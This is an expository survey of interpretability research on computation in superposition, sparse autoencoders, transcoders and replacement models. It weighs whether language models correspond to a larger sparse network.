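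A second neuron corrects this error. It responds to positive values of a and has a large negative output weight for b, so it pushes the output for b below zero, which the final ReLU turns into the correct 0. The network may miss b when both features are active, but sparse features are rarely active together. Elhage and colleagues called this arrangement asymmetric superposition with inhibition.

Gradient descent can therefore find shared computation, but this experiment doesn't show how much the sharing achieves. The 20 most important features carry about 99% of the total importance, so the loss is a poor measure of how well the network handles the other 80. Elhage and colleagues also warn against comparing losses at different levels of sparsity, because changing the sparsity changes the task. The output layer also has 100 ReLUs, so the network has many more nonlinear units than the 40 in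 its narrow layer.

### Fifty neurons for 100 functions

A better test compares a trained network with one that doesn't share computation, using the same data and a linear output layer. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) designed a suitable task in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, where they used it to test a method for splitting a network's weights into separate mechanisms. Their network has 50 ReLU neurons and 100 features. Each feature is active with probability 0.01, and its value x is then drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. The network has to output x + ReLU(x) for each feature.

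A fixed random embedding maps each feature to a unit vector in a 1,000-dimensional space. A residual connection carries the embedded vector past the neurons and adds it to their output. The x part of the target therefore gets through almost unchanged, and the 50 neurons only have to produce the 100 ReLU terms.

The baseline computes 50 of the ReLUs perfectly and ignores the rest. An active feature is positive half the time, and x² then averages 1/3, so ignoring it gives a mean squared error of 1/6. Since the baseline ignores half the features, its loss is 1/12, or 0.0833, per active feature.

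The trained network had a lower loss than this. It treated all 100 features nearly alike, although it undershot the target, giving about 1.6 instead of 2 for an input of 1. Braun and colleagues called this "compressed computation". They avoided the term "computation in superposition" because they suspected that the solution depended less on sparsity than it should, but their experiments didn't settle whether it did.

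### A linear term in the target

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to the residual connection. The 100 embedding directions are only nearly orthogonal, so the residual connection delivers each feature with a little of the others mixed in. If E is the embedding matrix, it delivers EᵀEx instead of x. To reach the target, the neurons have to supply

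ReLU(x) + Mx, where M = I − EᵀE.

The diagonal of M is zero, and the other entries are typically about 0.03 in magnitude. The original network is therefore equivalent to a plain layer of 50 neurons whose target is ReLU(x) plus a linear mixture of all the features.

Bhagat and colleagues trained this plain layer with several choices of M. It reproduced the original results with the M from the embedding, and its loss was also below the baseline with a random M. It lost its advantage on sparse inputs when M = 0.

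The mixing might still have helped training find a shared solution that would then work without the mixing. To test this, they took a network trained with mixing and continued training it on clean targets. Its loss immediately returned to the baseline. They also varied the size of the random entries in M from 0 to 0.08. The loss fell until the entries reached about 0.03, then rose again.

Clean targets offer no advantage because no way of sharing neurons can beat the baseline when one feature is active at a time. The network's 100 outputs for each feature, activated alone with value 1, form one column of a table. The correct table is the identity matrix, with 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere. But every column is a combination of the same 50 vectors, one for each neuron, so the table has rank at most 50 and its squared errors add up to at least 50. The baseline's squared errors add up to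 exactly 50. The neurons have no biases, so the same limit applies to other positive values.

Mixing gives the network an easier table to match. If none of the input weights is negative, which was mostly true of the trained network, the neurons are inactive for negative values and have to match I + M with a table of rank 50 for positive ones. The identity scales all directions equally, but adding M enlarges some and shrinks others, so the neurons can reproduce the 50 largest and leave out the 50 smallest. With mixing as strong as in the original model, this could reduce the loss from 0.0833 to about 0.064 at best. The same calculation gives the lowest loss when the random entries are between 0.02 and 0.03 in size, depending on whether M is symmetric.

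The trained weights fit this explanation. The neurons' input and output directions lay mostly in the 50-dimensional space in which M has positive eigenvalues. Bhagat and colleagues also constructed weights from M alone by factoring it into two smaller matrices, one with no negative entries. These weights beat the baseline for a range of mixing strengths, but the trained weights did better, so part of the solution remains unexplained. Shi and colleagues note that the loss curves come from single runs without error bars, but the main finding doesn't depend heavily on those curves, because the algebra rules out an advantage on clean targets when one feature is active.

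### Why the exponent of the loss matters

In *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the residual connection, so the target was exactly ReLU(x). They kept the 100 features and 50 neurons, and made each feature active with probability 0.02. Under squared error, the network again computed half the functions and ignored the others. When they trained it on the fourth power of each error instead, it learned all 100 about equally well.

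One measure of how evenly a network treats its features is the standard deviation of the features' errors divided by the mean error. This ratio is 1 if half the features have no error and the other half all have the same error. It was 0.999 under squared error, but between 0.028 and 0.046 for exponents of 2.5, 3, 4, 6 and 8, with almost no variation between runs.

The smallest case, one neuron shared by two features, shows why the exponent matters. Suppose only one feature is active at a time, with value 1. The neuron can compute the first feature's output exactly and ignore the second feature, or it can add the two inputs and send half the result to each output.

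| Solution | Outputs for feature 1 | Outputs for feature 2 | Total squared error | Total fourth-power error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated neuron | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Shared neuron | ½, ½ | ½, ½ | 1 | ¼ |

Both solutions have the same squared error. Any exponent above 2 favors the shared neuron, because four errors of ½ then add up to a smaller loss than one error of 1. Any exponent below 2 favors the dedicated neuron.

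In a larger network, the errors can spread over many more outputs. With 100 features and 50 neurons, the squared errors in the table of outputs add up to at least 50. The baseline concentrates them in 50 errors of size 1, whose fourth powers also add up to 50. If the network could spread the same total squared error evenly over all 10,000 entries, the fourth powers would add up to 0.25. The trained network didn't reach this ideal, but its fourth-power loss was 28 times lower than the baseline's and 26 times lower than that of a stronger baseline, which adds a constant offset to the outputs of the ignored features.

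By squared error, however, the shared solution is worse than the baseline when one positive feature is active. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim report that an active feature's output is on average only 0.81 times its correct value. The diagonal of the table therefore adds up to 81, and the squared entries of a table of rank 50 with this diagonal add up to at least 81²/50. The total squared error is then at least

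100 − 2 × 81 + 81²/50 ≈ 69,

which is 38% more than the baseline's 50. The "28 times" is an improvement only by the measure on which the network was trained.

The network has more squared error but avoids large errors. When one feature has value 1, its output is about 0.81, while the false outputs for the other features have a typical size of about 0.08 or slightly more. A later layer could easily separate the two with a threshold, but it could never recover a function that the baseline ignores. The proofs similarly require every reading to stay close to its correct value. But a language model's loss measures errors in its predictions, not in its hidden features, and nobody has shown that it rewards sharing in the same way.

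The limit on squared error also depends on the linear output layer. In the absolute-value network and the toy autoencoder, a final ReLU can remove some of the interference, which is probably why squared error was enough to produce sharing there.

### The learned code and the transplant test

In the network trained on fourth-power error, each feature has large positive weights (about 0.34) into five to seven of the 50 neurons and slightly negative weights (about −0.02) into the rest. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim call the set of neurons with large weights the feature's codeword. Each neuron belongs to the codewords of 10 to 12 features, so two codewords share about half a neuron on average.

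The output weights closely match a scaled pseudoinverse of the input matrix, which is the nearest thing to an inverse that a non-square matrix has. Replacing them with this pseudoinverse raised the loss by only 15%.

Apart from the codewords, three numbers describe most of the trained network. The researchers kept the learned codewords but gave all the large weights one value, all the small weights another, and the pseudoinverse a single scale. The loss was then 13% higher than the trained network's. Codewords designed by hand, with five neurons each and as little overlap as possible, did about as well, so the exact choice of neurons matters little if the codewords overlap only slightly. This resembles the random connections in the construction by Hänni and colleagues, although theirs computes ANDs of on-off features.

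Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested whether the codewords identify features to the output layer. They took the activations that one feature produced on its codeword neurons and placed them on the codeword neurons of a second feature. For every pair of features with codewords of equal length, the largest output was the second feature's.

This intervention shows that the output layer uses the set of active neurons, not their exact activations, to identify a feature. The result also matches what would happen if we switched one neuron off and another on in a larger network with one neuron per function. But the test used one feature at a time and checked only which output was largest. A decoder can pass such a test and still fail on combinations of features, as in the pentagon arrangement.

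The even distribution of errors also appeared in a network ten times larger, with 1,000 features and 500 neurons, though the researchers didn't check whether it used the same kind of code. *Neural Networks learn Bloom Filters* (Gibson, 2026) found similar codes on a different task, reporting which few of many inputs are active. A Bloom filter assigns each item several positions in a row of bits and stores a set by switching on the positions of its members. An item counts as present if all its positions are on. The trained network behaves much like this, but Gibson doesn't yet have a complete explanation of its weights.

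### Learning the AND of every pair

Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained a network to compute the AND of every pair of features, the problem for which Hänni and colleagues had designed their construction. The network had 100 on-off inputs, exactly three of them active at a time, and 1,000 ReLU neurons. A trained linear readout produced one output for each of the 4,950 pairs. Almost all pairs have no active input, so Newgas weighted the loss to give equal influence to pairs with none, one and two active inputs.

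The construction by Hänni and colleagues connects each neuron to a small fraction of the inputs. The trained network instead connected every neuron to every input, and each neuron used only two different weights, typically 0.1 for about three quarters of the inputs and −0.25 for the rest.

For any two inputs a and b, there are then four kinds of neuron, depending on the signs of their weights. With a bias of 0.05 and no other active inputs, their activations are:

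| a | b | Both weights positive | Only a's positive | Only b's positive | Both negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

To get the AND, the readout adds the average activations in the outer two columns, subtracts those in the middle two and multiplies the result by four. This gives 0, 0, 0 and 1. Other active inputs add noise, which the readout reduces by averaging over many neurons of each kind.

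Newgas estimated, without a rigorous proof, that the variance of the error is proportional to k²/m. By this estimate, the dense circuit is more accurate than the sparse construction when few inputs are active, because every neuron contributes to every output. The comparison applies mainly to much wider layers, because with 100 inputs and 1,000 neurons the sparse construction would also be dense. Its formula for the fraction of connections, log²n/√m, gives 0.67 with natural logarithms.

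The network kept sharing neurons between pairs even when it had enough to dedicate one to every pair, so a shortage of neurons can't be the only cause. With about ten or more active inputs and no more neurons than inputs, the solution broke down. Some networks output roughly 0.4(a + b), which isn't an AND, while in others the first layer's weights stayed at their initial random values.

Training the first layer helped surprisingly little. When Newgas froze that layer at random values and trained only the readout, the readout weights formed a similar pattern. The learned two-valued weights reduced the loss only by a constant factor. This agrees with the proof that a linear decoder can read ANDs from a random layer. The experiment confirms that many ANDs can share neurons, but it is weak evidence that gradient descent builds a special circuit for them.

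### Routing patterns in trained weights

*Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (Adler, Alistarh and Shavit, 2025) looks for shared computation in the signs of the weights, without examining activations. The aim was to find out whether training produces the method used in Adler and Shavit's earlier construction, which sends both inputs of an AND to the same set of neurons.

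One of their networks had 16 inputs, 16 neurons and a single output. It had to output "true" if at least one of eight input pairs had both inputs on. After training, the paired inputs 3 and 11 had positive weights into the same six neurons. Inputs 9 and 13, another pair, shared four neurons, including two of those six. These neurons had positive output weights and negative biases, so they responded most strongly when both inputs of a pair were on.

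Other neurons had negative output weights, so they counted against "true". Their weights on the two inputs of a pair tended to have opposite signs, so the neurons responded when only one of the two was on.

Adler and colleagues could reconstruct the formula from the first layer alone. For each input, they found the other input whose weights correlated most strongly with its own, ignoring signs, and guessed that the two formed a pair. This method recovered almost all the pairs when the network had seen enough data to learn the formula well.

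But 16 neurons are more than enough to give each of the eight ANDs its own neuron, so the sharing in this network is not evidence that training can fit more functions than neurons. Adler and colleagues suggest that overlapping solutions outnumber separate ones, which makes gradient descent more likely to reach an overlapping one.

They also tested harder formulas, with 32 inputs and up to 64 ANDs of four inputs each, on networks with 16, 32 or 64 neurons. Errors began to appear when the number of ANDs roughly reached the number of neurons. The number of available weights explains this. About half the neurons push the output toward "true", and each has about 16 positive weights, enough for four ANDs. With m neurons and c ANDs, each AND can therefore use about 2m/c neurons on average. The networks began to fail when this average fell below about two, which happens when c exceeds m.

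Adler and colleagues acknowledge that these networks don't really achieve superposition. They mention that networks can handle many more ANDs when each has only two inputs. Even then, a network with a single output doesn't have to make each AND separately available to a later layer, as the larger network in the simulation description would.

The patterns come from training. They were more common in trained networks than in random matrices with the same balance of signs. In a network with 32 neurons and four ANDs, the positive patterns formed within the first two passes through the data. The error was still high then, and disappeared only after the neurons that push the output away from "true" had also changed their patterns.

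### What these results establish about simulation

A lower loss is evidence for the weakest sense of simulation, in which a small network's outputs approximate those of a larger one. Even then, the loss must use the right target and measure of error. The network of Braun and colleagues beat its baseline because the target contained an extra linear term. The network trained on fourth-power error approximates all 100 functions, but when measured by squared error, it can be further from the larger network than a baseline that ignores half of them.

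Being able to read a function's output from a network doesn't show that training created the function or that the network uses it. For example, ANDs can be read from Newgas's frozen random layer. Shi and colleagues argue that an explanation also has to cover how the network produces the output and which later computation depends on it.

The transplant test comes closest to this because it changed the hidden activations and observed the effect on the output. It supports the claim that one trained layer matches a larger layer's response when a single feature replaces another. A stronger test would insert several features at once and compare their output values with those of the larger network. It would also need more layers, because simulating a larger network means computing with the results of earlier steps. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim leave open whether training still produces shared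 computation in deeper networks, and whether such networks learn anything like the error-correction layers in the proofs.

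## Whether language models correspond to one larger network

In a language model, unlike a toy network, researchers don't know what the features are or how many there are. They can still check whether the model's directions overlap as the theory predicts, and try to build a wider, sparser network that performs the same computation.

### Overlap in the output layer

Overlap is easiest to look for in the last matrix of a language model, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) treated each token as a feature and its row as the feature's direction. They examined four families of open models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. No row had a length of zero, so the models represent far more tokens than they have dimensions. The average squared cosine between rows was roughly proportional to 1/m, where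 m is the model's width.

This trend matches the theory's prediction, but it is weak evidence that training arranges token directions carefully. Random directions in m dimensions also have an average squared cosine of 1/m, and no arrangement of 50,000 directions in 768 dimensions could have an average much below that. The data were also noisy, and Liu and colleagues did not fit a line to them.

Some models are also far from the random value. The smallest GPT-2 uses the same matrix for its input and output tokens, and Luisto measured a mean cosine of 0.27 between its rows. The average squared cosine must then be at least 0.07, more than 50 times the random value of 1/768. Much of this overlap may be harmless, because a component shared by all rows would add the same amount to every token's reading, and the softmax depends only on differences between readings.

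### Loss and width

Liu and colleagues also used overlap to explain why wider models have lower loss. They trained a version of the 2022 toy network and used weight decay to control how many features it stored. Suppose the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/i^α. When the network stored only about m features, most of the loss came from the ones it dropped. For α above 1, this loss fell roughly as 1/m^(α−1). When the network stored all the features with overlapping directions, the loss came from interference and fell roughly as 1/m for a wide range of frequencies.

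To test the second prediction on language models, the team fitted the formula

loss = C/m^a + constant,

with a separate constant for each combination of four model families and four test datasets. Together with C and a, this makes 18 parameters. The best value of a was 0.91 ± 0.04, against a predicted value of 1. Published results for Chinchilla, another family of models, implied an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06.

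The exponents are close to 1, but the first is below 1 by more than twice its stated uncertainty. The constants include all loss that doesn't depend on width, which Liu and colleagues attribute partly to the unpredictability of language. The choice of tokens as features also matters. Token frequencies have an α of about 1, so a model that dropped most tokens would hardly improve with width. But if the relevant features are not tokens and have frequencies with an α of about 1.9, dropping features would produce the observed exponent without superposition.

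Wider models are usually deeper too, so some of the improvement may come from depth. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, proposed a formula that separates the two:

loss = c₁/τ^(1/3) + c₂/m + c₃/ℓ + L₀,

where τ measures training time, ℓ is the number of layers and L₀ is the loss that no model can avoid. If the formula is right, a model with the best shape for its size owes two thirds of its size-related loss to limited width and one third to limited depth. The evidence for these two terms is weaker than for training time in the Pythia models, which cover a limited range of sizes. In the Farseer family, width and depth grow in exact proportion, so no fit can separate them. Liu and Gore also acknowledge that most existing theories trace the falling loss to patterns in the data instead.

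Even a perfect fit would not favor the simulation description over dimensionality reduction, because the explanation requires only that many vectors share a space with relatively few dimensions, which is true under both descriptions.

### Sparse autoencoders

To write out a larger network, researchers first need its neurons. A sparse autoencoder looks for them at a single layer, using a large sample of activation vectors. It computes

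z = ReLU(Uh + b), ĥ = Dz + c,

where z has many more entries than h. Researchers call these entries latents, a neutral name that leaves open whether they correspond to the model's features. The columns of D are the estimated feature directions, and together they form a dictionary. Training minimizes

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ zᵢ,

which rewards accurate reconstruction and penalizes active latents. A common variant, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only a fixed number of the largest latents on each input.

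Shi and colleagues mention a published dictionary with 16 million latents for GPT-4 and another with 34 million for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, of which about 12 million were ever active. Researchers choose the number of latents in advance, so it isn't a measure of how many features the model has.

The dictionaries also leave a good deal out. For one layer of Google's Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues fitted the unexplained share of the activations' variance as

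0.186 + 2.708/N^0.317,

where N is the number of latents. This gives about 0.22 for a million latents. If the fit holds beyond the widths they measured, nearly a fifth of the variance would remain unexplained however wide the dictionary became.

However, a direction can have high variance and still matter little to the model's output. In another case that Shi and colleagues describe, a dictionary trained to reconstruct activations had 593 latents near one high-variance direction. Changing the activations along that direction had almost no effect on the model's output after the first token. A dictionary also trained to preserve the model's output had only two latents there. A larger network built from the first dictionary would contain hundreds of neurons for a direction the model barely uses.

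### Transcoders and replacement models

A sparse autoencoder gives, at best, the state of the larger network at one layer. To get its computation, researchers use transcoders.

A transformer alternates between attention, which moves information between tokens, and blocks of neurons called MLPs. Each adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, which later layers read. A transcoder replaces one MLP with a wider block in which only a few latents are active on any input. It has the same form as a sparse autoencoder but learns to predict the MLP's output from the MLP's input.

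Transcoders make connections between layers explicit. Suppose that latent i writes along the direction dᵢ and a later latent j reads along uⱼ. The direct contribution of i to j through the residual stream is

zᵢ⟨dᵢ, uⱼ⟩.

The inner product doesn't depend on the input, so it acts like a weight between two neurons of the larger network. This is the same idea as the virtual weights of Elhage and colleagues.

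But overlapping directions produce nonzero weights even between unrelated latents. Olah and others at Anthropic examined this problem in a 2025 report, which Shi and colleagues discuss. They found that for one feature of a one-layer language model, the weights caused by interference were about as large as some of the useful ones, so no cutoff could separate the two. Olah and his colleagues express low confidence in these findings. If the findings are right, a list of virtual weights does not yet show which latents are connected in the larger network.

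A cross-layer transcoder lets each latent contribute to the MLP outputs of its own layer and every later one. Replacing all of a model's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder gives a replacement model, which is the closest researchers have come to writing out the larger network. The replacement model keeps the original model's attention, so only the MLP part is larger.

### How closely replacement models match the original

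A full replacement model doesn't correct the transcoders' errors, so its predictions can differ from the original model's. *Understanding AI from the Inside* explains that researchers therefore use a local replacement model to study a particular prompt. The local model copies the attention patterns and normalization values from the original model's run on that prompt. At every layer, it also adds an error term, the difference between the transcoder's output and the correct output. These steps guarantee that the local model reproduces the original's activations exactly, so the match is not evidence of how good the latents are.

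A better measure is how much of the computation bypasses the error terms. Shi and colleagues give figures from Anthropic for an 18-layer model and 10 million latents. The share of the input's influence on the output that ran along paths without an error term was 37% with separate transcoders for each layer and 61% with a cross-layer transcoder. The average path also shortened from 3.7 steps to 2.3. Shorter paths pass through fewer error terms, so the higher score may partly reflect skipped layers instead of better approximations. When Anthropic's researchers applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, they found the explanations satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

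A wider, sparser network can sometimes stand in for the original on narrow tasks. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) tested models on prompts about storing and retrieving information. The replacement for a language model with 0.6 billion parameters had the same top prediction as the original 98.7% of the time. *DifFRACT* (2026) describes a replacement for all 32 MLPs of an image generator, without any error terms. On 512 prompts, it produced images qualitatively the same as the original's but not identical.

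Errors accumulate when researchers replace many layers at once. If each replaced layer left the top prediction unchanged on 98% of prompts, and failures were independent, replacing 32 layers would leave it unchanged on only about 52%. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found a similar decline in an image classifier. Accuracy stayed near the original model's when the researchers replaced only late layers, but fell when they replaced every layer for all parts of the image.

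Low error at each layer doesn't guarantee a good result either. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) trained replacement layers without an objective that helps them work with the original ones. The replacements still reconstructed the activations accurately, but the model's predictions moved further from the original's, especially when the last several layers were replaced. Small errors can therefore change the predictions a lot if they lie in directions that later layers use. The theoretical constructions of Hänni and colleagues avoid this by correcting errors after each step, but transcoders aren't guaranteed to do so.

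### Splitting and absorption

Latents tend to split as dictionaries grow. For example, one latent for apostrophes may be replaced by several for apostrophes in different contexts. This would not be expected if a language model simulated one definite larger network, because a sufficiently wide dictionary should then recover that network's neurons, and a wider one should recover nothing more.

The narrower latents could be real features that the smaller dictionary had merged, but the training objective can favor splitting even when the data contain no further features. Shi and colleagues describe a test by Makelov and colleagues on artificial data made of two round clusters in 100 dimensions. A dictionary with 1,000 randomly constructed latents had a lower training loss than the best dictionary with two latents, for sparsity penalties up to a fairly high level.

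The sparsity penalty can also distort which inputs activate a latent, an effect researchers call absorption. For example, a dictionary might have one latent for words that begin with S and another for the word "short". Both should be active on "short", but training can add the S direction to the column for "short" and leave the S latent off for that word. This lowers the penalty because one active latent gives the same reconstruction as two.

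Chanin and colleagues found a case like this in a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B. A latent for words beginning with S did not activate on "short". Switching off the latent for "short" greatly weakened the model's ability to name the word's first letter, while switching off any other latent had little effect. In a larger network built from this dictionary, the neuron for an initial S would not activate on "short" because of the sparsity penalty, not because of the language model.

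The directions in a large dictionary can also be broken down into smaller parts. Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder on the 49,152 directions of a GPT-2 dictionary. It had 2,304 latents, with about four active for each direction, and explained 55% of the variance. Many supposed neurons of the larger network may therefore be combinations of more basic ones. But the test used only the dictionary's weights, so it doesn't show which level of description the language model uses.

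### Different features from different seeds

A second test of uniqueness is to train the same dictionary twice from different random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, did this for an MLP in Meta's Llama 3 8B. With 131,000 latents, only 30% of the features appeared in both runs. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a complete list of the features a model uses.

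The amount of disagreement depends on the size and type of the dictionaries. Leask and colleagues trained two much smaller dictionaries, with 3,072 latents each, and 94% of the directions in the first had a close match in the second. Paulo and Belrose found that dictionaries trained with a sparsity penalty were more stable than TopK dictionaries.

Unstable latents can still capture real structure in the activations. Suppose that activations fill a plane evenly in all directions. Any two perpendicular axes describe the plane equally well, so one run may find one pair and another run a pair rotated by 45 degrees. No direction from the first run has a cosine above 0.71 with a direction from the second, but both pairs span the same plane.

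*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found that the unstable latents in trained dictionaries, those that varied between training runs, had little effect individually but lay mostly in low-dimensional subspaces that reappeared across runs. This is good evidence against the claim that sparse autoencoders invent their features. It gives less support to the claim that there is one larger network, because a subspace without preferred axes doesn't determine which neurons that network should have.

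### Latents that match ordinary neurons

Some latents do reappear, and many of them are neurons of the original model. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 published transcoders and found latents whose reading and writing directions both closely matched those of a single MLP neuron. In late layers of the Gemma 3 models, these latents accounted for more than half of all latent activity.

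They also trained pairs of transcoders with different seeds on one layer of Gemma 3 4B. The table shows how many latents had a close match in the other run, and how many of those also matched a neuron.

| Latents in the transcoder | Stable across seeds | Stable and matching a neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 |
| 65,000 | 13,000 | 9,600 |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,100 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 12,600 |
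| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 |

Making the transcoder about 32 times wider only slightly more than doubled the number of stable latents, to 22,000. Shabalin and Piotrowski compare this with the layer's 20,480 neurons, counting each neuron twice because its positive and negative activations can mean different things. The similarity is partly a coincidence, since fewer than half of the stable latents match a neuron. If they all did, there would be no larger network to find in this layer. The 11,500 that don't match a neuron are candidates for features that the layer represents with combinations of neurons.

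The latents that don't match neurons also do poorly at reproducing how the layer responds to small changes in its input. A layer's Jacobian is the matrix that describes these responses. The transcoder's Jacobian had a similarity of only about 0.3 to the original layer's, where 1 is perfect agreement. The latents that matched neurons also reached about 0.3 on their own, while the rest reached about 0.05. Transcoders can thus approximate a layer's output without responding to changes as the layer does. This counts against simulation in the strongest of the senses described earlier, which requires the two networks to respond alike to interventions. However, the Jacobian covers only very small changes, and the researchers did not test larger interventions.

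They also built a replacement model from the original neurons rather than from a larger network, keeping only the most active neurons on each token and adding a trained linear correction. Its predictions were closer to the original model's than those of the transcoders, although it reconstructed the activations less accurately.

Other results in the same study support superposition. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", three polysemantic neurons were active in one layer, and none was dedicated to the color. Some transcoder latents combined two to four neurons into a clean signal for red. Shabalin and Piotrowski also looked for units specific to 1,500 two-word phrases. For 76% of the phrases, the example that most strongly activated the best transcoder latent contained the phrase. Individual neurons passed the same test for almost none of the phrases. In a mixture-of-experts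 model, which has many more neurons, they matched 20%. This agrees with what Elhage and colleagues predicted, that such models would have less superposition.

Even if neurons are the right units inside an MLP, features can share dimensions between layers. The layer in this study has 10,240 neurons, but the residual stream of Gemma 3 4B has 2,560 dimensions, so the neurons' outputs must overlap when they enter it. Dimensionality reduction describes this step well, since the model computes the result in a wide layer and then carries it in a narrower vector.

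The instability of the other latents may also be partly an artifact of training. In the TopK transcoders, many of them stayed close to their random starting directions. In one transcoder, starting the latents at neuron directions raised the share that resembled a neuron from 11% to 92%, so the final dictionary depends heavily on where training begins. Shabalin and Piotrowski say they are uncertain what their results imply for computation in superposition.

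### Partly random dictionaries

Researchers often judge a dictionary by how well it reconstructs activations, how easily people or other models can describe its latents, and how useful the latents are for editing the model. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether good scores on these measures show that a dictionary has found the model's features. They trained some dictionaries whose directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting values. In others, they fixed either the directions or the encoder's weights at random values and trained the rest.

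The partly random dictionaries did almost as well as fully trained ones:

| Test | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of automated descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept from one latent | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The scores for descriptions are the most surprising. A language model described each latent based on the texts that activated it most strongly, and a second model used the description to predict which other texts would activate the latent. A latent can evidently have a clear meaning in this sense even if its direction is mostly random. With tens of thousands of latents, some will also match a given concept by chance.

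Training can tilt a latent strongly toward a feature even if the latent's direction stays partly random. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction at right angles to that start. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, the model used in the main tests, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. When the directions were completely fixed, the share of variance explained fell to 0.58 and the editing score to about 0.6. Shi and colleagues add that dictionaries with fixed random directions did much worse than trained ones in a more specific test, which required a few latents to control how GPT-2 tracks names in a sentence.

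Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not of sparse autoencoders in general. High scores on these tests do not show that the latents are the neurons of a larger network, and such a network could exist even if the scores were low.

Artificial data make this second point clearer because the true features are known. The same team generated activations from 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When all features were equally common, three of the four types of sparse autoencoder explained about two thirds of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. The fourth, TopK, recovered 99.9% of them. When some features were much rarer than others, TopK recovered 43% and the other three recovered between 7% and 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

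This was a demanding test. The formulas for reading features back, without their constants, give about 101 dimensions for recovering 20 active features out of 3,200 with sparse optimization, and about 161 with a single linear map. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) used a roomier space, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and about 34 active at a time. The features were correlated and arranged in hierarchies, as "golden retriever" falls under "dog". None of the sparse autoencoders they tested recovered the features perfectly. One type used the interference between features to improve its reconstruction without learning the features.

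Sparse autoencoders can therefore fail even when every feature is a single direction and the list of features is complete, so their failures on language models don't refute the existence of a larger network. But they do remove much of the evidence for one, because an autoencoder can reconstruct activations well and find features with sensible descriptions even when it has learned the wrong dictionary.

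### Curved and multidimensional features

A different problem arises if some features are not single directions. Engels and colleagues found the circles for days of the week mentioned earlier, and similar ones for months, in several language models. In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, transferring only the position on the circle from one prompt to another had most of the effect of transferring the whole layer. The smallest version of GPT-2 also has clear circles, but it answered only 8 of 49 questions about days correctly, so finding a clear circle in a model doesn't prove that the model uses it.

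Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic studied how a model tracks the number of characters in a line of text. The model represents the count along a curve that bends through several dimensions, and each latent responds to a limited range of counts. A dictionary with more latents can divide the curve into shorter ranges. Ten latents might each cover about ten characters, or fifty might each cover two. Nothing about the curve makes one of these numbers correct, so the size of the larger network is to some extent arbitrary.

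Similar results have appeared for a range of concepts. Shi and colleagues report that Bhalla and others trained five types of sparse autoencoder on Llama 3.1 8B. The autoencoders used far more latents to cover a curved concept than the number of dimensions it occupied. To represent calendar years, most autoencoders learned some latents for decades and others for final digits.

Prieto and colleagues showed that a circle of months can arise from compressing twelve ordinary features that are correlated with their neighbors, so a curved arrangement doesn't rule out one neuron per feature. Ivanitskiy and colleagues add that sparse coding can still find the local structure of features with more complicated shapes. Shabalin and Piotrowski's results partly answer the question of how finely to divide a curve. In Gemma 3 4B, seven of eight latents that responded to particular positions in a line closely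 followed the response of one original neuron, so the model itself may divide the curve into ranges, at least in that layer. However, those divisions belong to the existing network and aren't evidence of a larger one.

### Approximate simulation at several resolutions

Someone can favor the simulation description without claiming that there is exactly one larger network. Weather forecasters simulate the same atmosphere with coarse and fine grids, and neither grid is uniquely correct. Similarly, a language model might correspond approximately to a network with 100,000 neurons per layer and, in more detail, to one with a million. Features would then split because the second network describes the same model at a higher resolution.

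Evidence partly supports this reply. When Leask and colleagues took latents from a larger dictionary that had no close match in a smaller one and added them to the smaller one, its squared error fell by about 10%, so the larger dictionary contained information that the smaller one lacked. But the reply gets the direction of simulation backwards. A weather model simulates the atmosphere, which exists independently of the model, whereas researchers build the larger network, the replacement model, to imitate the language model. It is therefore more natural to say that the replacement model simulates the language model than the reverse.

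The idea of several resolutions must also be falsifiable. If every width counts as another valid resolution, no result about splitting could be evidence against it. One reasonable requirement is that a finer network should predict the effects of interventions better than a coarser one, not merely reconstruct activations better. Another is that each neuron in the coarse network should correspond to a consistent group of neurons in the fine network. Absorption violates the second requirement, because the general latent fails to activate on some inputs it should cover when a more specific latent activates instead.

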